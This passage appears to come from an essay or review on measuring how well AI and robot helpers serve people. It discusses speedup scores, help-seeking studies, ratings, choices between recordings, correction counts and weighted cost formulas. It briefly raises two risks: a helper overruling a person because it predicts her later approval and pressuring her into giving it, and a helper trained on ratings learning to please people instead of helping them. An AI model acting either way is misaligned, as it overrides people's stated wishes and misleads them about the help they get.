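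The drop in wins could be partly luck. The percentages are consistent with 150 matches for each agent in each group of 15 players, and with so few matches a gap of about five points is only about one standard error. But the retrained agent also won slightly less often in 10,000 simulated matches, so retraining probably lowered its win rate, as Gao and colleagues expected.

This approach serves the group's favourite goals rather than each player's own, so someone who cares only about winning would be worse off with the retrained agent. Gao and colleagues suggest partly remedying this by having the agent pursue the player's goals only when the team's chance of winning is above a threshold. The threshold should depend on how much the player cares about winning, which someone still has to find out.

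### Asking for help or being helped

People also have views on whether help should come uninvited. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues, 2025), 20 people built a 32-piece puzzle while a robot arm fetched some of the pieces. The researchers hid the 23rd piece in a cardboard box so that people would get stuck. Anyone who said "need help" could talk to a human assistant outside the room.

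After realising they needed help, people waited an average of 2.1 minutes before asking for it, about 12% of the time the task took. Two never asked. Even so, 14 of the 20 said they would rather ask a human for help than have one step in unasked. If the 20 people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would come up about one time in nine, so this is only moderate evidence of a preference.

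When San Martin and colleagues asked about a robot assistant instead, 11 people liked the idea of asking it for help and 11 liked the idea of it helping unasked. Some evidently liked both. These counts don't favour either option, though the paper concludes that people prefer robots that take the initiative. The counts suggest that people mind unrequested help less from a robot than from a person, and many explained that a robot wouldn't judge them.

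Several of their wishes would lower a speedup score. Seven people preferred hints to complete help, and five of those wanted the robot to point to the missing piece instead of bringing it. Nine worried about a robot that stepped in too quickly, and five about one that never stopped helping. In the table example, a helper that followed these wishes would point to the right cupboard and let the person fetch the glasses herself. This might take ten more steps than having the robot fetch them, but she might prefer it.

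Participants in the study had never used the kind of robot helper they were giving opinions about. The only help they received came from a human voice, and the robot just fetched pieces on command. Someone who says in an interview that they would welcome an attentive robot may feel differently after living with one for a week.

### When to ask for approval

*Endorsement* is the person's approval, on reflection, of what the helper did and how. It is narrower than liking the robot and broader than being satisfied with the table. A researcher could look for approval at three different times and may get different answers.

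Before the task, the person can say what she wants, as people did when they chose a bottle. She knows her own habits but not what will come up. During the task, she shows approval or disapproval by what she does, such as pushing a joystick the other way or taking a plate out of the dishwasher. These actions show irritation as it happens, but she is busy and sees only part of what the helper does. Afterwards, she can judge the whole episode. She could choose the left bottle, push left for a while, give in, and still rate her trust in the robot four out of five.

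To judge the help on reflection, she needs to know what the helper did, including what happened in the other room, and roughly what would have happened without it. She may also need time, because a plate in the wrong cupboard doesn't bother her until she looks for it the next morning. A questionnaire given as soon as the table is ready will miss that.

A person's later judgement shouldn't always override her earlier one, even though it rests on more information. If it did, a helper could overrule her whenever it predicted that she would approve later, and it could make that prediction come true by pressuring her. If she says beforehand that she wants to arrange the glasses herself, that settles the matter unless she changes her mind. Later approval is better evidence about things she couldn't have judged in advance, such as whether the heavy bottle was about to slip.

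### Ratings, choices and corrections

Ratings are the most common way to measure approval. *Watch-And-Help* used scales from 1 to 7, Gao and colleagues used 1 to 5 after every match, and Nikolaidis and colleagues combined several statements into one score for trust and another for collaboration. Ratings are easy to collect and cover the whole experience. But two people with the same opinion may give different scores, and people may be polite about a robot when its designers are in the room. They may also rate the result instead of the method, for example by giving a teammate a higher score after a win. Expectations affect ratings too, so the missing warning in the bottle study is a problem. The order of trials also matters, and in the interruption study the trial without a question always came first.

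Another way is to show the person two recorded episodes and ask which she would rather have had. This avoids the problem of scales, and the researcher can match the recordings for time so that they differ only in things like open doors or the order of work. Her choice can mislead, because someone watching a recording doesn't feel the wait for a robot to get out of a doorway and can't object to something the camera missed. It also shows only which episode she preferred, not whether either was acceptable. Including a recording of her working alone would help show that.

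A researcher can count corrections without asking the person any questions. A correction is when the person undoes something the helper did, such as by moving a plate back or closing a door it left open. The researcher needs to divide this count by the helper's total number of actions, because a helper that does almost nothing leaves almost nothing to undo. For example, two corrections in 20 actions is a better record than one in four.

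The main weakness of this measure is that people put up with problems without correcting them. In *Watch-And-Help*, the person whose helper kept taking the wine glass left it until last instead of fighting over it, so a count would have shown less conflict than there was. When participants were stuck, San Martin and colleagues saw signs of frustration or stress in 70% of them, including some who kept quiet for minutes. A person may leave a mistake alone because fixing it is more work than living with it. The count can also be too high, for example if she moves a plate because she has changed her mind about the table. A low count is therefore only weak evidence of approval, though a high one is fairly strong evidence that something is wrong.

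### Scoring by the person's own reward

In principle, a single score could cover everything the person cares about. In the assistance games mentioned earlier, the human's reward plays this role. For the dinner table, her reward might be the negative of this cost:

`cost = a × steps until ready + b × steps she works + c × doors left open + d × parts she wanted to do but lost`

The helper's score is then the cost it saves her. If *a* is 1 and the other weights are 0, the score is the number of steps saved. If only *b* counts, it is the effort saved. The penalty for idle steps in the previous section combines those two terms, so all of these scores are special cases with weights chosen by a researcher.

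Suppose a quick helper has the table ready after 80 steps but leaves five doors open and arranges the glasses, while a careful one takes 90 steps and does neither. Someone in a hurry might count each step as 1, each open door as 1, and losing the chance to arrange the glasses as 2. Someone who enjoys the evening might count each step as 0.5, each open door as 1, and losing the glasses as 20. To keep the example simple, *b* is 0 for both.

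| | Alone | Quick helper | Careful helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps until ready | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Speedup | - | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Cost to the person in a hurry | 100 | 87 | 90 |
| Cost to the person who enjoys it | 50 | 65 | 45 |

The person in a hurry is better off with either helper than with none, and does best with the quick one. The other person is better off with the careful helper, and the quick one leaves her worse off than having no helper, despite its speedup of 0.25.

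Nobody knows the weights. The person may not know them herself, and they may change between an ordinary day and a dinner party. Her choices between recordings can narrow them down. Suppose she is in a hurry and prefers 80 steps with five open doors to 90 steps with none, with everything else equal. Then five open doors matter less to her than ten extra steps, so each door matters less than two steps. If she chooses the other way, each door matters more than two steps. A series of such choices with different step counts would give an estimate of the weight of an open door, provided that she answers consistently. But each weight needs its own series, and her choices can't reveal a weight for something the researcher left out of the formula, such as the noise the helper makes.

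The experimenters guessed the weights on her behalf when they made the rejected bottle worth 11 points. A helper that optimises such a guess can score very well by doing what she didn't want.

A defender of speedup can reply that time is objective and comparable. Two laboratories that count steps in the same simulator will get the same number, whereas ratings depend on the question's wording and on who answers. Most people would also rather have the table ready sooner if nothing else changes. And a helper trained to earn high ratings might learn to please people instead of helping them, which is harder when the score is based on time.

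This is a good reason to keep measuring time, but not to measure only time. Counting steps is objective, but scoring only steps assumes that the person's weights *b*, *c* and *d* are all 0. Open doors, objects out of place, collisions and undone actions are about as easy to log in a simulator as steps, and researchers could publish them next to the speedup without knowing anyone's reward. Gao and colleagues did something similar when they asked players what they cared about and then measured it with the game's own statistics. The counts would be comparable between laboratories, and the person being helped would decide how many steps an open door is worth.
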